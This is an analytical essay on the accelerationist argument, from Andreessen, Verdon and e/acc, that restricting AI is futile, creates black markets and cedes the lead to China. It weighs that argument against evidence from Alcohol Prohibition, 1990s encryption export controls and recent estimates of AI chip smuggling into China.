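# The accelerationist case that banning AI is futile and helps China

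## What Andreessen, Verdon and their allies claim about banning AI

Since 2022 a loose group of technology investors and founders has argued that governments should not restrict artificial intelligence. They oppose bans, which forbid an activity by law; pauses, which stop it for a time; and slowdowns, which let it continue at a lower pace. The best-known early proposal came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from new technology, asked every laboratory to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. The investors and founders answer this and later proposals by arguing that restriction can't work, that it rewards the wrong people and that it gives China the lead. These arguments rest on different reasoning, although people often quote them as one, and the two best-known advocates,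 Marc Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon, emphasize different parts of it.

### Andreessen, Verdon and their stakes in AI

Marc Andreessen helped create Mosaic, an early web browser, then co-founded Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. Venture firms put investors' money into young companies. Their partners earn annual fees and a share of the profits, as Andreessen explained in mid-2023 in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He added that a16z's partners take an unusually small cut of the fees because the firm spends that money on a staff of more than 500, so their income depends more on how well the investments do. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen’s 2026 Outlook* (2026), venture portfolios back several conflicting outcomes at once, which means a16z needs the AI industry to keep growing but doesn't need any particular company to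 win. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, noted that he also sat on the board of Meta, a leading publisher of open-weight models (models that anyone with enough hardware can download and run).

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before co-founding Extropic, a startup developing a new kind of chip for running AI models. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* put Extropic's seed funding at about $14 million in late 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (2023), he names Nvidia's dominance in AI chips and the industry's reliance on the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML as points of failure. He presents his own hardware as a way around them, so his commercial interests align with his politics.

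Verdon is also "Beff Jezos", the once anonymous X account behind effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement holds that technological progress, especially in AI, should go faster and that markets should steer it. It started half as a joke. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a rough transcript of a Twitter conversation from early 2023, Verdon and a co-founder who posts as @bayeslord recall that they set out to troll effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. @bayeslord remembers speaking to audiences of five or ten at three or four in the morning. Andreessen, the "pmarca" of the title, told them he was an "un-ironic accelerationist" but wasn't sure he fully counted as an effective accelerationist.

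### The June 2023 essay

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) makes the case most fully. Andreessen begins with the benefits, such as a tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist, and calls the public fear of AI a moral panic. He argues that "Baptists and bootleggers" are behind the push for regulation, using the economist Bruce Yandle's name for the alliance of moral campaigners and profiteers that can push a regulation through. In the 1920s, Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining America, while bootleggers made fortunes selling it illegally. He applies the term to AI, where the Baptists sincerely fear that it will destroy humanity and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from startups and open-source competitors. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he writes, citing the growth of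 the biggest American banks after the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 crisis.

Andreessen uses Prohibition in this passage only to show who profits from a ban. He doesn't say that Americans kept drinking, or that a ban on AI would fail in the same way. His AI bootleggers are established firms that sell a legal product and are protected from competition by regulation, which is nearly the opposite of a black market. When he repeated the parallel on a podcast a month later, as Confino reported, he again spoke of a black market in liquor, while his complaint about AI was that big companies want "a government-protected cartel". His firm declined to say which companies he meant. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, objected that Andreessen questions everyone's motives except his own, though he too gets richer if AI succeeds.

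Andreessen grants that motives don't settle the matter, and then dismisses four of five common fears about AI. He argues that AI won't kill everyone, because evolution never shaped it and so it has no wish to. Worry about harmful output, he says, is a cover for censorship. He also argues that new machines have always brought more jobs at higher wages, and that AI won't concentrate wealth because its owners will get rich by selling it to everybody. He accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and discusses bans in response to it.

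Andreessen argues that banning AI wouldn't keep it from criminals, because it is "math and code" rather than a scarce material like plutonium, and anybody can learn to build it from free courses, papers and open-source software. To stop that, he says, a government would have to monitor every computer on earth, and he pictures "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters seizing rogue GPUs" (the chips that train and run AI). He thinks oppression on that scale would leave no society worth protecting. He would rather take the effort now spent on "the futile prospect of banning AI" and use it to enforce existing laws against hacking, theft and bioweapons, and to put AI to work on defence.

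Andreessen makes two claims: a ban that a free society could tolerate wouldn't stop AI, and it would be intolerable to enforce one that did, for example by having a world government seize every rogue GPU. Only the first is a claim that a ban is futile. Both depend on what the ban covers. No government could now recall the open-source models on people's hard drives, and "math and code" describes those well. The pause letter, however, was about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and training one of those takes an enormous amount of computing capacity, or compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) draws this contrast. The compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but compute sits in large data centres, where inspectors can find it and governments can restrict it.

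Enforcement might also look more like routine regulation than intrusive surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares one plan for chip rules with US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories register and submit to inspection, pharmacies prove they are secure, and a 30-day supply still costs $14. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* takes a middle position. It argues that hardware is the easiest part of AI to trace, but that so many chips are already in use that a full crackdown would take orders of magnitude more force than a partial one.

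The accelerationists know about this weak spot. In the early-2023 Twitter conversation, @bayeslord called chips "the most fragile point in the whole stack". A few weeks after the essay appeared, Andreessen conceded to Stratechery that chips and the machines that make them give governments something to control, much as plutonium does. But he doubted that the control would hold, arguing that if China can't buy from Nvidia, somebody else will sell to it.

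Accelerationists aren't the only ones who doubt that a ban could be enforced. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary on the pause letter published by Brookings, the Washington think tank, opposed a government moratorium partly because officials would never mount "prohibition-era-style raids" and could hardly detect a violation without a whistleblower. That judgment assumes that computing power is easy to get and has endless innocent uses, which is true of small amounts. The main disagreement between Brookings and the United Nations is whether it is also true of the amounts needed for frontier training.

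The essay's closing argument is about China rather than enforcement. Andreessen writes that China sees AI as a means of "authoritarian population control" and intends to spread it abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps like TikTok. He thinks the greatest risk is that China wins "global AI dominance". In response he borrows Ronald Reagan's line on the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose", and wants American and Western AI to dominate everywhere, including in China. He never estimates how big the American lead is, or how much of it a six-month pause would use up.

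Stratechery's interviewer asked Andreessen whether support for open-source AI was hard to reconcile with beating China. Andreessen answered that he assumes Chinese spies get "nightly updates" from the American labs anyway, so China will have state-of-the-art AI whatever happens. This answer defends open source but weakens the case for racing China. If China copies American work every night, the United States would find it hard to keep a lead however fast it moved, and slowing down would leave China less to copy.

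### The manifesto and the e/acc notes

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) restated the case as a set of beliefs in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He declares his belief in accelerationism, puts @BasedBeffJezos first in a list of patron saints, and lists enemies, among them the precautionary principle, which would have developers show that a technology is harmless before they release it. He also adds a moral charge, writing that "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He names car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire as causes of death that AI can fix, but doesn't estimate how many lives it would save or how soon. The manifesto never mentions China; the closest it comes is a warning that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals".

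This is in tension with the June essay. The charge that slowing AI kills people assumes that a ban would stop somebody, since a ban that nobody obeyed would delay no cures. The two positions are consistent if a ban would stop hospitals and law-abiding laboratories but not criminals or Beijing, though Andreessen doesn't say this explicitly.

The e/acc case is older and more abstract. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in Verdon's newsletter in 2022, starts from the thermodynamic claim that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy. On this view, life is one such arrangement, and companies and states are larger ones. Capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to organisations that make good use of them. Two arguments against central control follow from this view.

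One is about information. Officials at the top of a hierarchy see only part of a society, and reports lose detail on the way up. The officials then predict the effect of a new rule with a crude model, and in a chaotic system small errors grow until the prediction is worthless. Total surveillance wouldn't save them, since no model simple enough for people to understand can capture the whole system. The only reference to China comes at this point: a "CCP-style panopticon" is the example of a state that sees everything and fails anyway. (Economists will recognise Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem", which Andreessen also cites in the manifesto.)

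The other argument is about variation, and it borrows a result from population genetics, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the version that e/acc uses, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members:

d(average fitness)/dt ∝ Var(fitness)

By analogy with Fisher's theorem, rules that make companies more alike reduce the variance that adaptation depends on, so adaptation slows. The theorem itself concerns inherited differences between organisms, and the notes contain no derivation that extends it to companies and laws.

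The argument against central control is a respectable case against planning an economy, but a weaker one against a ban. A regulator who wants to forbid training runs above a certain size only has to find the big data centres, not steer a complex system toward a goal. Central control is also supposed to lose out only "on sufficiently long timescales", so there is no date by which the prediction could be proved wrong. And if the theory is right, a centrally run China should fall behind on its own.

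Verdon says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that America's strength is its variance, and that closing AI off for geopolitical reasons would throw away "our main advantage over our near peer competitors". He argues that a movement for slowing down serves "our adversaries more than it serves us". His example is Germany, where green movements brought about the closure of nuclear power plants and the country came to depend on Russian energy. He also suspects foreign adversaries of amplifying such movements, though he calls this thought "more conspiratorial" and offers no evidence. The German case illustrates how a country can weaken itself by giving up a technology when a rival sells the substitute, but it applies to an AI pause only if Americans would end up relying on Chinese models in the meantime.

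Verdon also fears a "government backed AI cartel", in which a few large firms and the state share a monopoly on AI. He accepts some constraints. He says that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that customers will want outside audits. Fridman objected that markets suffer from manipulation and imperfect information, and that slowing AI development can spread power as well as concentrate it.

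### Statements since 2024

Andreessen's position has hardly changed. In *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, a January 2024 episode of Conversations with Tyler, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that governments should regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself. A drug designed by AI, for example, should need the same approval as any other drug. He expected a world with two AI powers, the United States and China, and described the European Union as "absolutely determined to ban everything". Mind Matters quotes his own recollection of a private meeting with senior Biden officials who, he says, meant to confine AI to two or three large companies under direct government control. He says he told them he couldn't see how they would ban open-source AI, since "it's just math and code on the internet".

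In June 2026, Andreessen told Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS that many of the biggest barriers to progress lie in regulation, policy choices and infrastructure (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), from a month later, covers the growing push to restrict open models, which Andreessen's co-founder Horowitz opposes on grounds of security, innovation and competition. In late 2024, Verdon spoke to Reason about a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the American right to bear arms. He returned to the pause debate in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview for the documentary *Machine God*.

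### Who predicts a black market?

Neither Andreessen nor Verdon is known to have clearly said that a ban would create a black market in AI. The 2022 notes contain no such statement, and neither do the June 2023 essay's passages on bans and on China.

Some remarks come close to this argument without making it. According to diyhpl.us, Andreessen imagined in the early-2023 Twitter conversation a century in which "renegade kids" try to unlock the models that big companies have locked down, but those kids are getting around the limits on a legal product. @bayeslord came closer to the economic argument, saying that when companies keep powerful models to themselves and everyone else has weak ones, building a powerful one "for nefarious purposes" pays well. Andreessen's remark that somebody will always sell chips to China is about getting around export controls, the limits governments put on selling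 hardware abroad.

A less famous ally makes the argument that a ban would be futile most plainly in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a reply to the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The writer, who regards creating such minds as a cosmic duty, predicts that after a Western ban research would move to China, that North Korea or Iran could pursue it covertly, and that criminals and terrorists "might develop black-market versions using leaked code or underground labs". The article adapts an old slogan about guns to argue that "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports a similar warning that a blanket prohibition would "drive research underground".

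Mindplex gives no examples of the black market it predicts, and its prediction combines different things. Research that moves to China is legal there, and a secret state programme doesn't sell anything. Only the criminals' version is a black market in the ordinary sense of illegal trade, and an underground lab would still need a source of chips.

### Three propositions to test

Evidence can count for or against the case once it takes this form:

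1. Bans fail. When a government forbids something that people want and know how to make, the activity falls only a little or soon recovers. A ban that cut the activity sharply for years, with policing that a free society could accept, would be a counterexample. For AI, the answer may differ between copying an existing model and training a new one at the frontier.

2. Bans breed black markets. Nearly every prohibition leads to some smuggling, so finding some proves little. The proposition matters if the illegal trade grows large enough to undo much of what the ban was for, or puts the banned thing into more dangerous hands.

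3. Bans cede the lead to China. American restrictions would have to shrink the gap in frontier AI, or reverse it, by more than would have happened anyway. Testing this takes a measure of the gap and some idea of how fast Chinese developers would move with less American work to learn from. It also takes a ban that at least partly succeeds, because one that failed completely at home would leave the American lead where it was.

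## Alcohol Prohibition and encryption controls: do bans fail?

### Who wants a rule, and who gains from it

Yandle, the economist behind "Baptists and bootleggers", went to Washington in 1976 to teach regulators some economics and found that many of them already knew it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls reviewing proposed federal rules that cost a great deal and achieved little. Yet the companies that would have to pay sometimes worried that he might get the rules scrapped. So he tried different assumptions. Regulators might be minimizing their own costs rather than everybody else's, since a uniform rule is easy to enforce and leaves few decisions to get wrong. Companies and unions might want protection from competition and new technology, which an expensive rule can provide as long as the public has a nobler reason to support it.

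His example was a Sunday closing law, which shuts bars and liquor stores for one day a week. Baptists lobby for it, bootleggers get a day without legal competitors, and officials get a law that is easy to administer. Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers "want to limit competition, not intake", so they would support a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking. The details of a rule therefore matter. The US Clean Air Act of 1977 required costly scrubbers (devices that clean exhaust) at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. This pleased both most environmental groups and the sellers of dirty coal.

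Andreessen moves the bootlegger story from Sunday closing laws to national Prohibition, which changes who gets hurt. Sunday closing laws shut saloons for one day a week, while Prohibition shut down the legal trade altogether. According to Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, the United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none a decade later. Andreessen casts big established firms as the bootleggers of AI, but such firms were the victims of Prohibition. His complaint about AI is closer to Yandle's scrubber case, where legal businesses gained from the rule.

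Yandle's theory predicts who will support a rule and who will profit from it, but not whether the rule will work or is a good idea. In one of Yandle's own cases, courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser, which had its own timberland, earned 81% more in one quarter than it had a year before. It profited because the restriction worked, so less timber reached the market and the price shot up. A rule that everybody ignored wouldn't have helped the company. So the claim that big AI companies would gain from regulation is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation can't restrain anyone.

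Opponents of a rule can have financial motives too. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) note in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* that some of repeal's most generous backers were very rich people who hoped liquor taxes would spare them higher taxes on income and inheritance.

Andreessen's modern example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He is right that the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 are "much, much larger now". But most things measured in dollars grew over those years, and some of the biggest jumps came before the act. During the 2008 crisis, JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch. To blame the law, Andreessen would have to show that big banks outgrew small ones by more than they would have without it, and he offers no such comparison. The law could plausibly have had this effect, because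 compliance staff cost a small bank proportionally more. But it put some of its toughest requirements, such as regular stress tests, on the largest banks, which is the opposite of the fine print Yandle tells readers to look for. Congress also never ordered the big banks to split up, so their growth isn't evidence that a ban failed.

### What Prohibition did to drinking

Prohibition, which lasted from January 1920 to December 1933, was a narrower ban than people tend to remember. It outlawed making, selling and transporting alcohol, but federal law still allowed people to drink it and to keep a private supply at home.

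Nobody knows exactly how much Americans drank during Prohibition, because illegal sales weren't recorded. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel inferred it from deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness, using how these measures moved with alcohol sales in ordinary years. They estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose over several years to 60–70%. It stayed there just after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

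Each of these indicators has problems. Arrests depend on how strictly police enforce the law, and cirrhosis takes years to develop. The timing of the fall in cirrhosis deaths is a bigger problem. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) shows that these deaths had been falling since 1908 and were near their lowest level by 1919, the year before national Prohibition began. State bans don't seem to explain this, since the steepest falls came in states that had none. Wartime limits on brewing and distilling may have contributed, along with the war itself, the 1918 influenza and a collapse in immigration.

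To separate Prohibition from what came before it, Dills and Miron fitted a model in which this year's cirrhosis death rate, c(t), depends on last year's and on whether national Prohibition was in force, P(t). In simplified form:

c(t) = ρ · c(t−1) + θ · P(t) + other influences

The other influences include taxes, income and the age of the population. The estimate of ρ was about 0.87, so about half of a sudden drop remains five years later. Much of the low cirrhosis of the 1920s was therefore left over from the fall before 1920. Prohibition itself, the θ term, cut the death rate by 10–20%, although individual versions of the model ranged from a 31% cut to a 21% increase. Cirrhosis is an imperfect measure of drinking because it mostly reflects heavy drinkers, who may be least deterred by a higher price, so moderate drinking could have fallen further.

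*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) gives the most sceptical estimate, concluding that the effect on drinking was modest and "possibly even" positive. Prohibition may have made liquor more attractive, or bootleggers, who paid no taxes and followed no regulations, may have been able to sell it almost as cheaply as before. Miron wrote or co-wrote all three of these studies, and their estimates range from a large reduction to none, which suggests how much the result depends on the method.

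Other researchers have found larger effects. Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, corrected the dates at which state bans took effect and accounted for counties that were already dry. They found that the prohibition laws of 1900–1920 significantly reduced deaths, whereas Dills and Miron had found almost no effect from state bans. Jacks and colleagues looked at the years after repeal, when legal sales could be counted again. Americans drank 37% as much per person in 1934 as at the 1910 peak, and 58% as much in 1939. They didn't pass the old peak until the 1970s. The 1934 figure is probably too low because sales records exclude bootleg alcohol, and the Depression had also left people with less to spend. But cigarettes, which stayed legal, fell by only about 15% between 1929 and 1933, so poverty alone is unlikely to explain a gap that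 large.

García-Jimeno (2016), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, attributes the recovery of drinking during Prohibition largely to changes in local enforcement. As communities learned what living under Prohibition was like, they changed how strictly they policed it, and the alcohol market grew back to 60% of its former size. On this account, the ban weakened because voters and officials lost the will to enforce it, not because it was unenforceable. An accelerationist can fairly reply that bans normally fail this way.

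Prohibition was widely evaded, but according to most of the evidence it still reduced drinking for years. A market at 60% of its old size is a very large illegal market, but it is also 40% smaller than before. People who say that Prohibition "didn't work" usually have only the size of the illegal market in mind. Jacks and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the popular picture comes from places like New York and Chicago, which may never have been dry in practice.

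### The black market in liquor

The evidence better supports the second proposition, that bans breed black markets. When the breweries shut, production moved to small operators and smugglers. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* explains that a bootlegger's largest cost is avoiding detection, which favours strong, compact drinks over bulky ones. Beer prices rose by more than 700%, but spirits prices rose by only 270%. Cato says Americans ended up drinking more spirits than before Prohibition. Skeptic agrees that spirits made a comeback but says their volume never returned to the earlier level.

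Some of the liquor was also poisonous. Bootleggers took industrial alcohol, which was still legal, and redistilled it for drinking. In the mid-1920s the federal government responded by requiring manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is nearly impossible to remove. Jacks and colleagues estimate that repeal prevented 3,277 accidental deaths a year in cities, mostly by giving people clean alcohol again. In earlier work they found that infant deaths rose by 2.4 per thousand births in counties that allowed alcohol again, and they conclude that repeal's immediate effect on public health was probably negative overall.

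Studies disagree about whether Prohibition increased murder. García-Jimeno attributes a 15% rise in the homicide rate to Prohibition enforcement. *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?* (Owens, 2011) compared states as they passed and repealed their liquor laws, and found no average increase in murders when alcohol became illegal. *Murder and the black market* (Livingston, 2016) found that state bans reduced murders in cities at first and had no measurable effect after three years of enforcement. *Evidence from Prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (Owens, 2014) may reconcile these results. It found that killings of people in their twenties rose while those of people in their thirties fell, which is roughly what one would expect if violence from the illegal trade increased and violence from drunkenness decreased.

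### Encryption, or "math and code" in the 1990s

Andreessen could say that alcohol is the wrong precedent for AI because it is a physical thing. Encryption software is a much closer one because it is math and code. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government treated it as a weapon. Before 1994, according to the lecture slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, a company needed an individual munitions licence to export encryption software. The State Department then began to allow exports of approved products to approved countries without one, and the industry understood this to cover keys of up to 40 bits.

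A key is a string of ones and zeros, and every extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has 2^40 of them, about 1.1 trillion, which a group of computers can try one by one. A 128-bit key has 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38. The longer key is therefore 2^88 times as hard to guess, or roughly 3 × 10^26. (A news report from the time, *WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995), put the gap at "a trillion times", which is too low by a factor of about 300 trillion.)

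Netscape, the company Andreessen had co-founded, made a browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans. Government policy forced it to use a weaker scheme abroad, Sandberg reported in *French Hacker Cracks Netscape Code, Shrugging Off U.S. Encryption Scheme* (1995). In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer, posted a recording of a session protected by the 40-bit version and challenged people to read it. A month later Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, announced that he had. He used 120 networked computers, two of them supercomputers, according to Garfinkel in *Netscape security encryption is cracked* (1995). They found the key by brute force, trying keys for eight days until one worked. Another team using the same method had beaten him by two hours. Later that month volunteers broke a second message in less than 32 hours. At Doligez's speed, a 128-bit key would have taken about 7 ×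 10^24 years.

Few Americans got the strong version either. In *Re: SSL message broken*, a post to a security mailing list, Metzger (1995) complained that Netscape could sell the strong version in shops but couldn't offer it for download, so "99% of the public" used the export version. That number is a guess, but the download restriction did steer people to the export version. Anybody abroad who cared about security had alternatives. An Australian programmer had written a free version of Netscape's security protocol, a British company was already running a 128-bit server, and PGP, a strong program for encrypting email, had spread around the world.

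The encryption controls are good evidence for Andreessen's worry about who obeys a ban. They again had an effect, but much of it fell on the wrong people. Determined foreigners still got strong encryption, while millions of ordinary people who never thought about it were left with weak encryption. Some of the damage outlived the rules. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked modern browsers or servers into falling back on export-grade keys.

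By the late 1990s the controls had little support outside the security agencies. American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals, and online commerce needed encryption that a student with access to a computer lab couldn't break. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, holding that code is speech. That year the government moved responsibility for most commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that cracked a 56-bit key in under three days, which weakened the case for raising the legal limit on key length only slightly. In January 2000 the government let companies export mass-market encryption of any key length after a one-time review.

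Unlike an AI ban, the encryption controls always left Americans free to write strong encryption and use it at home. The controls tested whether a government can stop finished code from crossing a border, not whether it can stop people from producing it.

### Where frontier AI differs

Both precedents went badly for the people enforcing them, for reasons that apply unevenly to AI. Four properties do most of the work:

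| | Alcohol | Encryption software | Training a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of production | Low; a household can ferment fruit | Low; mainly a few programmers' time | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more |
| Number of producers | Potentially millions | Thousands, in many countries | A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Visibility of the inputs | Poor; sugar, fruit and grain have countless other uses | Almost none; any computer will do | High; huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings with enormous power supplies |
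| Ease of copying the finished product | None; someone must make and move every bottle | Free and immediate | Free and immediate, once someone has the trained parameters |

A published AI model is like encryption software, because it is a file and someone has already paid for the training that produced it. The US government could stop American companies from hosting the model and discourage businesses from using it, much as the export rules kept strong encryption out of most people's browsers. But this would not remove the copies already on people's hard drives.

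Training a new frontier model looks more like running a large brewery before 1920. Prohibition closed the large breweries almost completely, since a brewery is hard to hide. Small producers undid much of the ban by making substitutes that were worse than the old product but still got people drunk. Frontier AI has no good equivalent of these small producers. A thousand hobbyists with gaming computers can copy and modify an existing model, but they don't have the computing power to train the next one.

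But parts of the comparison count against a ban. Industrial alcohol was a legal product with many uses, and bootleggers diverted it on a large scale. Data centres are legal too, and an operator could claim to be serving ordinary customers while training a forbidden model. As well as checking where the chips were, inspectors would then have to check what they were doing, which is harder. The cost of training a model of any given ability also falls as methods and chips improve, so a fixed limit that binds only a few giant companies today would have to bind many more later. And if the trained parameters leaked even once, the model would belong in the encryption column instead of the right-hand one.

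## Chip export controls: how large is the black market, and what has it undone?

American limits on selling AI chips to China are a better test of the black-market claim than restrictions on liquor or encryption. They cover something that frontier training needs, and researchers can estimate how many chips have been smuggled despite them. The limits also have a clear aim to judge them by, which is to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute to build and run frontier AI.

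### The rules since October 2022

The US Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when Commerce began to require a licence for that chip too. Commerce lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

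Other rules changed direction just as quickly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips across most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in December it allowed sales to China of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Only about 40,000 have arrived, by the estimate of Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

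In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to ship AI chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. The threshold for "significant" is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100s, the chip researchers use as a standard unit. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is an American company. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on trained models.

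### How many chips got through

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. In the best-known early attempt, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, these chips made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, but the range ran from 1% to 40%. CNAS multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold. Journalists had found roughly 70 to 100 dealers, but a typical dealer might have sold anywhere from 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

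*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the most detailed estimate. It combines one estimate from the export end of the trade with another from the Chinese end. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legal supply chains or went missing by the end of 2025. The researchers reduced that figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. They then scaled it up to a median of about 530,000 by assuming that prosecutors and reporters had found about a quarter of the trade, a rate based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. For the Chinese end, they updated the CNAS dealer model and got about 700,000. Their combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

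The two methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, and both sets rely heavily on the same few journalists.

Well over a third of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips comes from about 50,000 chips whose whereabouts are disputed. They were among at least 136,000 Nvidia chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought to rent out from data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia couldn't find them when it audited the company in late 2025. It has since said that it found "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies any smuggling. But according to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

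The criminal cases are large too, though prosecutors have yet to prove most of them in court. In the biggest, employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment to a front company. The indictment says that most of it went on to China but specifies only $510 million worth. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles over another $300 million of servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds a common pattern in the prosecutions, in which legitimate-looking companies moved the goods through Southeast Asia.

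SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, gives a higher estimate. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If those chips resemble the ones in the Supermicro case, that could be as much as two million H100-equivalents, though this figure seems to include 2026 and Epoch AI's doesn't. Most of the underlying data is private, but the public part shows a mismatch in trade statistics: China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. The prices are more telling, because servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is what AI servers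 cost. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar but smaller discrepancy in trade records: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

### What the smuggling undid

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. The low end of the range implies about a fifth, and the high end more than half. At the median, smuggling increased China's compute by roughly 55% over what it had bought legally or made itself.

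The trade looks much smaller next to America's supply. The smuggled chips came to about 3% of the world's compute, similar to what the American lab xAI had at the time. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI. As a rough estimate from these figures, smuggling cut America's compute advantage over China from about 13 to 1 to between 8 and 9 to 1.

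The following figures, in H100-equivalents, are Epoch AI's estimates or follow from them:

| | Compute |
|---|---|
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 |
| Bought legally or made by China through 2025 | About 1.2 million |
| In the United States at the end of 2025 | About 16 million |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's expected output in 2026 | 23 million |

Smuggled chips also resell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese buyer gets only half to two-thirds as many for the same money. Prices were rising in late 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a black-market rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million.

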